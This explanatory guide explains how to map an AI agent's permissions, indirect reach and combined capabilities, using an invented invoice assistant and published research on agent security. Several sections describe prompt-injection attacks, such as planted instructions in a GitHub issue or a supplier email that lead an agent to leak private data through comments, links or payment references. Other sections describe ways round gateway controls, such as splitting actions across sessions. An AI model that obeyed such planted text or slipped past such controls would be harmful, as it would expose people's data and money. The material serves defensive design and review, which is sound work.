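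The study examined published code, and many MCP servers run on a user's own computer, where outsiders may be unable to reach them. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 7,973 servers live on the internet, of which 3,233 (40.55 percent) offered their tools without any authentication. Most of the unprotected servers they sampled seemed to be tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer database. Anyone who could connect could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses.

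Both percentages are high enough that a tracer should ask whether a firm's connector is unsafe, though neither gives the odds for a particular firm. If the invoice assistant reaches the accounting system through an MCP server, the tracer needs to know which people and programs can connect to that server and whether it ties each authorization to the caller. If it doesn't, any person or program that can connect can create draft payments, including those missing from a list of the assistant's users. The fault may be in how someone built the server, since Huang and colleagues note that the MCP specification does not cause it.

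### How separation of duties breaks

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no one person can complete it alone. In accounts payable, whoever maintains suppliers' bank details should not also prepare payments, because a person who did both could send the money to their own account.

At the invoice firm, no single account can both edit supplier records and draft payments. The assistant can still do both, because it can edit the spreadsheet that the nightly job uses.

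To catch this, the tracer lists the pairs of duties that must stay separate and checks whether the agent can do or influence both duties in any pair. If it can, there is a conflict. The assistant can do or influence both drafting a payment and changing bank details. Checking each account separately would miss that combination.

The clerk who releases the payments is still a separate person, but may check each draft against the supplier list. If the assistant has changed the list, the two will match. The clerk needs a source that the assistant can't alter, such as a phone number from a signed contract kept outside the folder. The firm could also move the spreadsheet out of the assistant's reach.

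Before the firm had an assistant, the 12 staff with edit access could change bank details this way. The assistant adds the power to draft the payment, and it lets outsiders attempt both with a single email. A shared agent can also combine duties openly. One example in Wing's article is an agent that approves change requests, makes the changes to live systems and then logs them. A firm that assigns approval and execution to different employees would lose that separation by giving both to one agent.

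### Facebook's friend permissions

For several years, a Facebook user who installed an app could consent to share their friends' data with it, such as the pages the friends had liked, unless the friends had changed a separate setting. Facebook announced in 2014 that it would end most of this access, and did so for existing apps in 2015.

By then the academic Aleksandr Kogan had used a personality quiz to collect such data for Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. In its 2019 case against the consultancy, the US Federal Trade Commission found that the quiz app had taken data from 250,000 to 270,000 US users who installed it, and from 50 million to 65 million of their friends. That is roughly 200 friends for each person who agreed.

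The number of users who consent to an app reveals little about how many people's data it can reach. According to the Australian Information Commissioner, about 53 people in Australia installed the app, and it could access the data of about 311,000 Australians. Facebook limits an account to 5,000 friends, so those 53 people could have exposed at most 265,000 others. Friends in other countries who installed the app must have exposed the rest.

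The invoice assistant has a similar ratio. One administrator gave it access to information about 1,600 people by approving the mailbox and the folder.

### What data protection law asks

"Consent" on an OAuth screen means an account holder or administrator authorises an application. In data protection law, it means a person's agreement to the use of their own information. The administrator who approved the assistant therefore did not consent on behalf of the 1,400 supplier contacts.

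The firm may not need their consent. Consent is one of six legal grounds for using personal information under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies in the EU and, in a separate version, in the UK. A firm can often rely on its legitimate interests instead, if it weighs them against the interests of the people concerned. Letting an agent read a supplier's invoice would be easier to justify than letting it read unrelated mail about the bookkeeper's illness, because suppliers expect the firm to process their invoices.

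The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report setting out its early views on AI agents in January 2026. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes that the report is not formal guidance, but much of it restates existing law. The report's chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* says organisations remain responsible for what their agents do with personal information. They must be open about its use, even with people they have no direct relationship with, and if they obtained the information from someone else, they must tell the people it concerns within a reasonable period. The ICO calls use that people don't know about "invisible processing". If an agent is likely to create a high risk for people, the organisation must also carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks and how to reduce them.

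Data minimisation has the most immediate effect on the example. An organisation may process only the information it needs for a stated purpose, and the ICO adds that it should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful later. Invoice work doesn't require salary data, so the firm should move the payroll file out of the assistant's reach. That would reduce the number of people the assistant can read about from 1,600 to 1,400 without changing any scopes. The firm should also check that its privacy notice covers the assistant and that supplier contacts are likely to see the notice.

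### Whether one user's consent can be enough

Someone who connects an agent to their own mailbox already has the right to read and search its messages, and may use a spam filter that reads every one. One could therefore see the agent as another tool for handling mail they lawfully hold, and argue that requiring permission from every correspondent would let any one of them veto its use. The GDPR also exempts individuals' purely personal or household activities, but the exemption doesn't cover a firm, or a company that processes the mail for its own purposes.

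One objection to relying on users' consent is that their messages can reveal information about people outside the conversation. *An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which Alice and Bob both allow their email provider to analyse their messages for marketing. When Alice writes to Bob about Carol, the provider learns a good deal about Carol, who has not consented. The EU's data protection regulators objected to this result. Their joint working party said that using data about someone like Carol must also comply with the GDPR. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, wanted a rule that processing based on users' consent must not harm the rights of other people in their messages. The proposal, a regulation on electronic communications, never became law.

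Under both recommendations, Alice and Bob can't consent for Carol, so the provider needs a separate justification for using her data, though it doesn't always have to be her consent. That seems the better reading for agents too, because it protects Carol without letting her veto Bob's spam filter.

Canada's Privacy Commissioner found in 2019 that Facebook had not obtained meaningful consent from the friends of people who installed the quiz app. A federal judge dismissed the commissioner's case in 2023, but an appeal court reversed that decision in 2024, partly because the friends had no chance to learn what the app would do with their data.

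*Who are you?* (2026) proposes controls on agents that read message archives. The messaging platform would notify the other person in a conversation, honour a refusal for that conversation and allow access to be withdrawn later. The paper also describes how an agent can avoid these controls. An AI assistant released in August reads a local copy of the user's archive, which the platform cannot control.

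Even on the platform, notice would reach Bob's correspondents but not Carol, whom they only mention. Some people can't respond at all. The paper's lead author built an AI imitation of themselves from a personal archive that included confidences from friends who had since died. When nobody can notify or ask someone, the remaining protection is to keep that person's messages out of the agent's reach.

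## Permissions that combine, and authority passed to other agents

The invoice assistant can break the firm's separation of duties because it can both edit the supplier spreadsheet and create draft payments. An administrator who approved those permissions on different days would have had little reason to refuse either one. Reviewing permissions one at a time misses this kind of problem because the harm depends on what else the agent can do. Permissions can combine in the same way across several agents, when one leaves a file for another or hands over part of a task.

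### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

The best-known dangerous combination leads to data theft. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three capabilities that no agent should have at once: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker can control, and a way to send information out. The argument builds on prompt injection, a term coined by Willison, a software developer. Text planted by an attacker can lead the agent to fetch private data and send it out. The theft needs all three capabilities, so removing any one prevents it.

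The invoice assistant has all three, even though it cannot send email.

| Grant | Why a reviewer would approve it | What it adds to the combination |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoices mailbox | Suppliers send their invoices there | Text from anyone who knows the address |
| Read and write in the Finance folder | The assistant files invoices there | Private data, including the payroll file and the portal password |
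| Create draft payments | A person releases each draft | A reference field that the recipient can read |

The route by which data can leave is usually the hardest to spot, because no permission is named for it. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request as such a route, even one that only loads an image or offers a link, because the web address can contain the stolen text. If the assistant answers a clerk's question with such a link, the clerk could send part of the payroll file to an attacker by clicking it. The tracer should therefore check where the assistant's answers appear as well as what it has been granted.

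In 2025 Willison thought there was a "very good chance" that a model would obey a web page telling it to email private data. Some later tests found lower rates. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) cites a public competition that subjected 13 leading models to 272,000 attacks, which succeeded at rates from 0.5 to 8.5 percent, depending on the model. A separate benchmark of six models found rates of 13 to 43 percent. Even a 0.5 percent rate does not adequately protect a mailbox that anyone can write to, because an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, which real ones are not, 200 emails with a 0.5 percent chance each would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

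Willison lists cases from 2023 to 2025 in products including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave, which a vendor can do when it controls the whole product. But if a firm connects one company's mail tool to another company's payment tool, neither company can fix the resulting combination, so Willison advises people who mix tools to avoid such combinations entirely. He distrusts filters advertised as catching 95 percent of attacks, because an attacker needs only one attack to get through.

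Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports the same recommendation to companies from Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They advise against letting any one component hold all three capabilities, and they also want controls outside the model. A separate policy engine should refuse every tool call that no rule allows, and a person should approve high-impact actions however confident the model is. For a shared agent, the software should filter records by the requesting user's permissions before they reach the model. That would stop the purchasing clerk from learning salaries through the invoice assistant.

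Checking each call doesn't solve the problem of combinations, though, unless the policy engine also takes earlier calls into account. Otherwise, it could allow the assistant to read the payroll file, because the assistant has access to the folder, and later allow a draft payment with a salary in the reference field.

### The GitHub Agentic Workflows finding

In July 2026 the security company Noma showed how this combination could leak private code from GitHub. A GitHub code repository can be public or private, and people report problems with a public one by posting "issues". GitHub's Agentic Workflows feature lets an organisation describe a task in plain text and have an AI agent carry it out when something happens in a repository.

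InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes the workflow that Noma examined. When someone assigned an issue, the agent read its title and text and posted a comment in reply. The agent could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Someone setting up a support agent might want all of these permissions, but an attacker could hide instructions in a public issue and get the agent to copy private material into a public comment.

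SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that a single crafted GitHub issue was enough to cause such a leak. *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos* adds that the attacker needed no coding skills, existing access or stolen credentials.

GitHub had warned of this route in March, writing in *Under the hood* (2026) that a misled agent could put secrets into public issues, pull requests (proposed code changes) and comments. Its first mitigation was to run the agent in an isolated container with a firewall limiting its internet access. The firewall can stop the agent from contacting an attacker's server, but not from leaking secrets in a comment on GitHub itself when posting comments is part of the agent's job.

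SiliconANGLE calls the problem a critical vulnerability in GitHub's feature, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) emphasises how the workflow was set up. Either way, an organisation can protect itself by narrowing the grant. An agent that answers public issues usually needs only read access to the public repository it serves.

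A year earlier, Willison had described an attack that exploited the same combination in GitHub's own MCP server, which let an agent read public issues, access private repositories and create pull requests. *GitInject* (2026) describes the same pattern in agents that help build and test software. These agents read contributions from strangers while holding a token inherited from the workflow they run in, so they can end up with the combination without anyone choosing it for them.

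### Splitting the work between agents

The invoice firm can't stop the assistant from reading mail from strangers, because that is how invoices arrive. But it can move the payroll file and the password out of the folder. It can also have the accounting system fill in the payment reference from the invoice number, so that the assistant can't write in that field.

Another option is to split the work between two agents. One could read the mail and save a summary of each invoice in the Finance folder, and the other could read the summaries and draft the payments. The payments agent would never open an email, but it would still read a planted instruction if the first agent copied one into a summary. The split works only if the summaries cannot contain instructions, for example because they hold just an amount, a date and an invoice number in fixed formats.

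Ensuring that no single agent has all three capabilities is therefore not enough. Someone also has to check what the agents can do together, and each added agent creates more combinations to check. Ten permissions, for example, form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

### Parisel's compositional blast radius

Parisel's score for links between agents offers a way to screen these combinations. It measures the distance between two actions in an organisation, which Parisel calls the "compositional blast radius". For actions a and b it is

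d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D+1)

As before, D is the depth of the lowest unit that contains both resources (0 for the whole firm, 1 for a department, 2 for a team), and F is the sensitivity multiplier, from 1 to 2. Each resource gets a label based on the confidentiality and integrity of its data and on whether it controls approvals or access. It also inherits the labels of the units above it. If the two resources have different multipliers, F is the larger one.

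With a multiplier of 1.5, the scores are:

| Lowest unit containing both | D | 2^−(2D+1) | d(a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 2 | 0.03125 | 0.046875 |
| Department | 1 | 0.125 | 0.1875 |
| Whole firm | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

A pair of actions in different departments scores four times as high as a pair in the same department. Since F can at most double a score, sensitivity changes the ranking only among pairs at the same level.

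### The influence graph

Parisel's graph of agents has an arrow from each agent that can write to a resource to each agent that can read it. Arrows also connect agents that can message each other directly. Parisel treats every message channel as two-way, because even an agent that only receives tasks can send planted instructions back in its results.

When two agents share a resource, the link's score is the largest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read. The distance at the shared resource is zero, so the score reflects how far apart the agents' other permissions are. The graph includes only links whose scores reach the security team's threshold.

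Suppose the purchasing department has its own agent, which reads the department's purchase orders and also reads the Finance folder to see which suppliers the firm has paid. The invoice assistant writes to that folder, so there is a possible link from the assistant to the purchasing agent. The folder and the purchase orders are in different departments, so with a multiplier of 1.5 the score is 0.75. A threshold of 0.5 would include the arrow. There would be an arrow back only if the purchasing agent could send the assistant a message or write something that the assistant reads.

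Following the arrows from an agent shows its own actions and those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others. Parisel calls this the agent's effective autonomy. The estimate is deliberately cautious and may overstate what the agent can do. For example, the invoice assistant may be able to mislead the purchasing agent but not make it do everything it has permission to do.

The graph can also reveal problems with approvals. Suppose another agent in the finance department decides whether the assistant may edit the supplier list, and bases its decision on a justification that the assistant writes. The assistant can then influence its own approval, which Parisel calls decision manipulation. Separate reviews of the two agents could easily miss this, since each agent's behavior looks normal on its own.

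If both agents work only within finance, a threshold of 0.5 hides this conflict, just as it hides the link to the nightly job. The test for decision manipulation uses only the links in the graph, so it would find nothing. Parisel's example includes a real link that scores about 0.014, which a threshold of about 0.219 removes. A firm can run the approval test with a threshold of zero, which keeps every link. Parisel proves that lowering the threshold never removes a conflict already found. The extra computing is minor. For 20 agents with 30 actions each, the shared-resource links require at most 342,000 comparisons.

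### Distance is not harm

The score measures how far apart two actions are in the organisation, not how much damage they could do. Changing a supplier's bank details and drafting a payment to that supplier are both finance actions, so with a multiplier of 1.5 they score 0.1875. Reading the canteen menu in one department and the room bookings in another scores at least 0.5. Reading a folder and deleting everything in it scores zero, because both actions apply to the same resource. Parisel acknowledges this last limit and leaves the severity of operations to future work.

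The score can therefore help a large organisation find links between departments that nobody has examined, but it can't replace the weights on a reach map. The paper illustrates the method with an invented organisation of ten agents and doesn't test it on a real one, so it gives no estimate of how many flagged links would matter.

### What a token records when an agent delegates

Agents can also pass on authority deliberately. The invoice assistant might start a second agent, a filing helper, to sort invoices into the right subfolders. The file service then needs to identify which agent is acting, for whom, and with what limits.

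The OAuth Token Exchange standard (RFC 8693, published in 2020) lets a program trade one token for another when it passes work on. Muruaga explains that the new token can contain nested "act" entries, which record the chain of parties acting for the user. If the head of accounts payable delegates work to the assistant and the assistant passes some to the helper, the token can name all three. A "may_act" entry limits who may act for whom.

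In *AIP*, Prakash (2026) claims instead that token exchange leaves no record of the original chain. Muruaga is more specific and names the entries that hold the record. But this shows only that a token can carry the chain, so a tracer should inspect a real token from the firm's sign-in service before relying on it.

Even a complete record of the chain would not limit what the helper can do. As Muruaga points out, Token Exchange doesn't make each new token narrower than the last, ban particular combinations of actions, or take into account what an agent has already done. The file service could receive a record of exactly how the helper got its authority and still let it delete the whole folder.

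### Tokens that holders can only narrow

With ordinary OAuth, only the sign-in service can narrow a token's scope. Some other kinds of token let an agent add restrictions before passing the token on. The assistant could take a token for the whole Finance folder, limit it to reading one subfolder for an hour, and give the restricted token to the helper. The helper could narrow it further but could not restore the access the assistant had removed.

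Macaroons, which date from 2014, work this way. Each added condition changes the token's signature, and a later holder can't undo the change. Prakash identifies two drawbacks: anyone who can check a macaroon can also forge one, because both require the same shared secret, and the conditions are too simple for complicated rules.

Biscuit, a newer format, uses public-key signatures, so a service can check a token without being able to forge one. Each holder adds a signed block, which can contain rules in a small logic language. Biscuit specifies only the token, not how to identify an agent or how to send the token with a request to an MCP server.

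Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) builds these parts around Biscuit. The first block sets the permissions, a spending limit and how many times agents may pass the token on (three by default). Every later block must give a reason for the delegation. When the agent finishes the work, it can add a signed report of the result and its cost, but by default nobody else checks the report.

In Prakash's tests, AIP rejected all 600 attempts to break its rules, 100 of each of six kinds. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds but missed delegating too many times and omitting the reason, because they have no rules against either. These results show that AIP enforces the rules it adds, but they don't show that those rules prevent real attacks.

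Narrowing limits each token separately. AIP's spending limit caps each token, not the running total, so an agent with a 50-cent limit could give two helpers tokens for 50 cents each. Narrow tokens can also allow together what none of them allows alone. One helper might be allowed only to read the payroll file and another only to write payment references, but if the first can pass text to the second, a salary can still leave the firm in a payment reference.

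### The Agentic Principal Chain

Muruaga's Agentic Principal Chain addresses both gaps by keeping a shared record of the session, which is one run of a task from the user's request to the task's end. The chain consists of the user, the agent that receives the task, and every agent it passes work to. All the agents' tool calls go through a gateway outside the language models. The gateway keeps the permissions, the running totals and the history of actions, so a misled agent can't alter them.

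A scope in this system has four parts: permitted resources (R), permitted types of action (A), permitted classes of data (D) and banned combinations (X). When one agent delegates to another, the gateway combines the delegating agent's scope with the scope of the receiving agent's role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The new agent gets only the resources, actions and data that both scopes allow, and it must obey the bans in both. An agent further down the chain therefore never has more permissions or fewer bans than the one before it.

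The gateway also gives each resource a weight from 0 to 1. Muruaga's default formula is 0.4 times the share of people or systems affected, plus 0.4 times how hard the harm is to reverse, plus 0.2 times the sensitivity of the data. In Muruaga's examples a calendar entry scores 0.14 and sending an external email 0.78. Each agent has a ceiling, and the gateway keeps a total of how much of it the chain has already used. An agent p can still reach

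BR(p) = R(p) ∩ {r : weight(r) ≤ ceiling(p) − used(p)}

These are the permitted resources whose individual weights fit within what is left of the ceiling.

Suppose the invoice assistant's weights are 0.2 for the mailbox, 0.3 for the Finance folder and 0.4 for draft payments. These weights use a different scale from the earlier ones. The filing helper's role permits access to the same three resources, but the firm has given the helper a lower ceiling.

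| Agent | Ceiling | Used | Left | Resources still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice assistant | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Mailbox, folder, draft payments |
| Filing helper | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Mailbox, folder |

The helper loses permission to draft payments because that permission has a weight of 0.4 and the helper has only 0.3 left. Muruaga's stricter default multiplies the ceiling by 0.7 at each delegation. Under that default, the helper would have a ceiling of 0.42, with 0.22 left, and could open only the mailbox.

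"Still open" applies to each resource considered separately. If opening the folder uses 0.3, the assistant has only 0.1 left and then can't open any of the three. The firm has to set ceilings with the whole task in mind, or the assistant will stop before the task is done.

### Why permitted reach cannot grow along the chain

Muruaga proves that an agent can never reach more permitted resources than the agent that delegated to it. The proof follows from the rules for each delegation:

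- The new agent's permitted resources are a subset of the delegating agent's.
- Its ceiling is no higher.
- Its "used" total is no lower, because it starts from the delegating agent's total.
- The amount left is therefore no larger, so every resource that fits within it also fits within what the delegating agent had left.

The same reasoning applies to every later delegation, so the result holds for a chain of any length. If an attacker takes over the helper, the helper's scope and remaining budget still limit what it can open. Reach may stay the same from one agent to the next, because a lower ceiling removes nothing if every resource still fits under it.

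The proof assumes that the attacker has not taken over the gateway and that every request goes through the gateway. If the helper's software also held a copy of the assistant's ID and secret, a thief could use them to call the file service directly and would face only the limits that the file service enforces.

The theorem also covers only resources in the permitted set R, so it leaves out most indirect reach. For example, the supplier list is outside the helper's scope, but if the helper can write to the Finance folder, it can change a bank account number in the spreadsheet. The nightly job will then copy the change into the supplier list, and the assistant's next draft payment to that supplier will go to the wrong account, even though the helper has lost access to draft payments.

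A reach map can help the firm set better weights. It shows that the folder feeds the supplier list, so the firm could raise the folder's weight from 0.3 to 0.35. The assistant, with 0.4 left, could still open the folder, but the helper, with 0.3, could not. The helper needs the folder to file invoices, though, so moving the spreadsheet is the better solution.

### Banning combinations of actions

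The gateway deals with Willison's problem through its list of banned combinations. Muruaga's basic example is a ban on reading confidential data and sending something outside in the same session. Once an agent has done one, the gateway refuses the other. The list can also ban longer sequences, such as reading a document, writing it to another file and then sending that file to a colleague. In Muruaga's tests, each setting needed three to nine banned pairs and up to eight longer sequences.

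Muruaga also proves that the bans prevent every forbidden outcome if the list is complete, meaning that each outcome requires at least one listed pair of actions. When an agent tries to complete a pair, the gateway finds the earlier action in the session's history and refuses the later one. The gateway has to check actions one at a time, or two agents could each take one of the paired actions at the same moment.

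The list is hard to write because Muruaga's method assigns each tool to one type of action. The invoice firm might want to ban editing the supplier spreadsheet and drafting a payment in the same session. But the assistant may use the same "write file" tool to edit the spreadsheet and to file invoices. A ban on writing a file and then drafting a payment would therefore stop its normal work of filing invoices and drafting payments. The firm would need a separate tool for editing the spreadsheet.

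Even then, an agent could edit the spreadsheet in one session and draft the payment in the next, because the gateway starts a new history for each session. Muruaga tested such a split and confirmed that the system allows it. At the invoice firm, the copying job runs at night, so the two actions could easily fall into different sessions.

### Results and costs

Muruaga evaluated the system on 3,154 instances, mostly from three public benchmarks for agent security. InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench supply attacks that use an agent's tools. AgentDojo also gives agents ordinary office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. In the AgentDojo security test, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate call, so the results don't depend on whether the model would have resisted the attack.

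| Benchmark and attack | Success without the system | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| Agent Security Bench, disruptive | 100% | 0% |
| Agent Security Bench, stealthy | 100% | 30.0% |
| AgentDojo, sending data or money out | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

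The system works best against attacks that need several steps. Most of the direct-harm attacks in InjecAgent still succeed because they need only one action, which the agent has permission to take. The results also depend heavily on the list of bans. When Muruaga removed one pair from the InjecAgent list, the success rate for stealing data rose from 0 to 39.9 percent. Four of the 18 AgentDojo attacks that got through did so because the list had no ban on reading and then deleting.

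The protection made the agents less useful. Muruaga measured how often they completed the user's task across 949 combinations of task and attack. The rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when the test simulated a person approving those actions. In banking, the setting closest to the invoice firm's, completion fell from 68.8 percent to 50.0 percent without approvals and to 58.8 percent with them. The simulation left out the time that real approvals take and the risk that a busy clerk approves an action without checking it.

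Both Muruaga's and Parisel's papers are single-author preprints. Muruaga, not an outside team, designed the extra set of 43 test cases: 24 attacks and 19 cases that the system should allow. None of the tests took place in a working organisation. In Muruaga's comparison, Progent, another system that restricts agents' tool calls, also stopped every AgentDojo attack, and it preserved slightly more of the agents' usefulness in banking and office tasks. So banning combinations may not be the only way to get these results.

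The bans blocked every attempt in AgentDojo's banking tests to send money to the attacker, but that result may not carry over to the invoice assistant. The assistant's job is to read an invoice and then draft a payment, so the firm would have to allow that sequence. If a supplier's email contained a false account number and the assistant used it, the gateway would allow the payment because the action, the resource and the order of actions are all permitted. Stopping the payment would require checking the account number.

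## Writing the grant record and naming an owner

By now the tracer knows that the invoice assistant can reach five systems or functions, read data on about 1,600 people and influence the account number on a payment. The administrator who has to stop the assistant on a Sunday and the manager who decides whether to keep it for another quarter both need these findings. The grant record puts them in one document with the agent's mandate, its grants, an owner and an expiry date.

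The Australian Signals Directorate and five counterparts from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026. It describes an invented firm that checks an agent's permissions only once. The firm gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the agent's own account did everything. A grant record would have given someone a list of permissions to question and a date to question them, though it would not have stopped the attacker.

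### What goes in the record

The record starts with the agent's identity, written as it appears in the logs, because an investigator usually starts from a log entry and has to find the record from it. The identity should also belong to that agent alone. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports on a survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. In 43 percent of their organisations, agents used a shared or generic service account, and in 31 percent agents could work under a person's identity. A firm that does either can't shut off the agent's account without also shutting off whoever else uses it.

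The mandate should be plain enough for a clerk to judge whether a new task falls within it. "Supports invoice processing" would cover almost anything. In July 2026 Microsoft described how an agent's access grows when nobody holds it to a defined task. A team gives the agent a read-only role, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants broader access than intended instead of rethinking the role. With a written mandate, the team can see that fixing problems is a new task that needs a new decision. But the mandate doesn't enforce its own limits, so each one needs a matching limit in the grants wherever the service allows it.

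Each grant gets its own line, with the exact scope, the resource and the account that holds it. People can then find a grant they have to remove and check any line against the service's settings.

When a grant reaches something indirectly, the record has to include the path as well as the destination. If it listed only "supplier list", an administrator would see that the accounting key can't edit supplier records, and would delete the entry as a mistake. The path through the spreadsheet and the nightly job shows the administrator why the entry is there and where to break the connection.

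The grant record lists the people and roles and notes how the tracer counted them. It puts any conflicting duties on a separate line, because an approver could easily miss them in a list of single grants.

The record also needs a start date, an expiry date and a renewal condition, which must be met before anyone extends the mandate. Without a condition, the owner has nothing to check on the expiry date and will probably renew anyway. The last fields are the steps to revoke access and the reach map's date and version. The version matters because the approver accepted one map, and a later trace may find that the grant reaches more than that map showed.

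### The invoice assistant's record

The names, dates and account details below are invented. The file permission is one that Microsoft offers for access to selected files and folders.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent's identity | Invoice assistant. Account "svc-invoice" for mail and files; API key "invoice-01" for the accounting system |
| Mandate | Read invoices that arrive in the invoices mailbox, file them, compare them with earlier ones and prepare draft payments. Tell staff when a supplier will be paid. Do not release payments, change supplier details or pass work to other agents |
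| Grant 1 | Application Mail.Read in Exchange Online, for the invoices mailbox only. Account: svc-invoice. No Mail.Read in Entra ID |
| Grant 2 | Files.SelectedOperations.Selected, with the write role on the Finance folder: read, create, change and delete. Account: svc-invoice. An attempt to share the folder failed on 3 March |
| Grant 3 | Create draft payments in the accounting system. Key: invoice-01. The key cannot release drafts or edit supplier records |
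| Direct reach | Invoices mailbox, Finance folder, draft payments |
| Indirect reach | Supplier portal, by way of the Finance folder and the password file. Supplier list, by way of the Finance folder, the supplier spreadsheet and the nightly job |
| Beyond an approval | The bank, once a clerk releases a draft |
| People it can read about | 1,400 supplier contacts, by sender address; 200 staff in the payroll file; an unknown number of people whom the mail mentions |
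| People its actions affect | Suppliers awaiting payment. The payroll clerk confirmed on 2 March that the payroll run uses a different copy of the file |
| People who can instruct it | 12 staff with edit access to the folder, all 200 staff through questions, and anyone who can send email |
| People who can see its output | All 200 staff, and suppliers through the payment reference |
| Conflicting duties | Changing bank details and preparing payments |
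| Owner | Janet Hughes, head of accounts payable |
| Deputy | Owen Price, accounts payable supervisor |
| Approver | Karen Doyle, finance director |
| Technical administrator | Imran Shah, IT |
| Alerts | To Hughes and Price by phone, with a copy to Shah |
| Start and expiry | 8 March 2027 to 7 June 2027 |
| Conditions of approval | By 19 March, Shah moves the spreadsheet, the password file and the payroll file out of the folder and changes the portal password. Until then, a clerk confirms every changed account number by phone, using the number in the signed contract |
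| Renewal condition | The team still uses the assistant, and a new trace finds no path to the supplier list |
| Steps to revoke | 1. Hughes or Price disables svc-invoice. 2. Hughes or Price deletes invoice-01. 3. Shah changes the portal password. 4. The clerks stop releasing the assistant's drafts. 5. Price compares the supplier list with the signed contracts |
| Reach map | Version 1, 3 March 2027. The password search covered all messages in the mailbox |

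The record describes what the assistant could reach on 3 March, even though Shah has agreed to close two of the paths. If the tracer had left out the supplier list because of that promise and Shah then forgot to move the spreadsheet, the record would omit the assistant's most dangerous connection. Once the files are gone, a new trace should find only the three systems the assistant reaches directly, and that result belongs in version 2 of the map.

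Revoking the grant takes five steps because no single action undoes everything. Disabling svc-invoice stops the assistant from signing in to mail and files, but the accounting key is separate and would still work until someone deletes it. Neither step helps if the assistant has already copied the portal password or changed the spreadsheet. Microsoft advises teams to practise disabling an agent, replacing its credentials and reversing its actions. A practice run at the invoice firm would show whether Price has permission to delete the accounting key.

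### Who can be an owner

An owner has to know the work well enough to notice when the agent does it badly. Hughes knows that forty drafts on the last day of the month is normal and that two payments to the same small supplier in one week is unusual. An IT administrator reading the same log would see only that each action was permitted.

Hughes must also be able to end the mandate without waiting for someone else. For this she needs only permission to disable one account and delete one key, not an administrator's full powers. Many people who answer for AI lack that kind of control. ITPro's *CIOs and CTOs are making high-stakes decisions with incomplete information* covers an IBM survey of 2,000 technology executives, two-thirds of whom said they had to take responsibility for AI systems they could not realistically supervise. IBM sells tools for governing AI, so it has an interest in the result.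 Still, entering such a person in the owner field wouldn't give them any more control.

The third requirement is that alerts reach the owner. If the accounting system sends its alert about a changed bank account to a shared IT mailbox, Hughes may not find out until a supplier complains that it hasn't been paid. The deputy has to meet the same three requirements, or the firm has no owner whenever Hughes is on holiday. Price qualifies partly because he doesn't release payments. A deputy who did could influence what the assistant drafts and then release the payment.

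Firms easily confuse the owner with other people who had a part in setting up the agent.

| Role | What the person does | Why that isn't enough to make them the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | Builds or sets up the agent | May have moved to other work, or never have done the task the agent does |
| Approver | Accepts the reach and sets conditions | May look at the agent only when someone asks for a decision |
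| Technical administrator | Adds and removes permissions | Can stop the agent but may not know when to |

One person can hold more than one of these roles. Hughes set up the assistant and owns it, which is reasonable because it does her team's work. She shouldn't also approve it, since she is the person who most wants it running.

In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 28 percent of organisations held security or IT responsible when an agent did something unintended, and 25 percent held development or engineering responsible. Only 18 percent named a business or product owner, and 15 percent were unsure. The technical teams can probably act fastest, but the business owner is more likely to recognise a wrong payment.

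### Personal, shared and vendor-run agents

The employee who uses a personal agent seems to be its obvious owner. In another article contributed to The Hacker News, Wing calls these agents the easiest to govern because they work within the user's permissions and lose access when the user does. That is true if every grant is a delegated permission, but it may not be for an agent with an API key or a connection that a whole team shares. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody’s watching how they use it* (2026) describes findings by Nudge Security, which sells software for discovering such agents. Nudge warns that an agent's access may stay the same when its creator changes roles. The logs also often record the agent's actions under the employee's identity, so an investigator can't easily tell which actions were the agent's.

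A firm could require a full record for every personal agent. Among Nudge's customers with at least one agent, the median organisation had seven, which is manageable, but about 44 percent had more than ten. Employees would have to spend time on the paperwork, and some would avoid it by not reporting their agents. Using one standing record for all personal agents that stay within fixed limits, such as reading the user's own mail and calendar, would take less work. Any agent that goes beyond those limits would need its own record. With a shared record, the firm doesn't trace each agent's indirect reach, so it will miss cases such as an employee whose mailbox contains an administrator's password.

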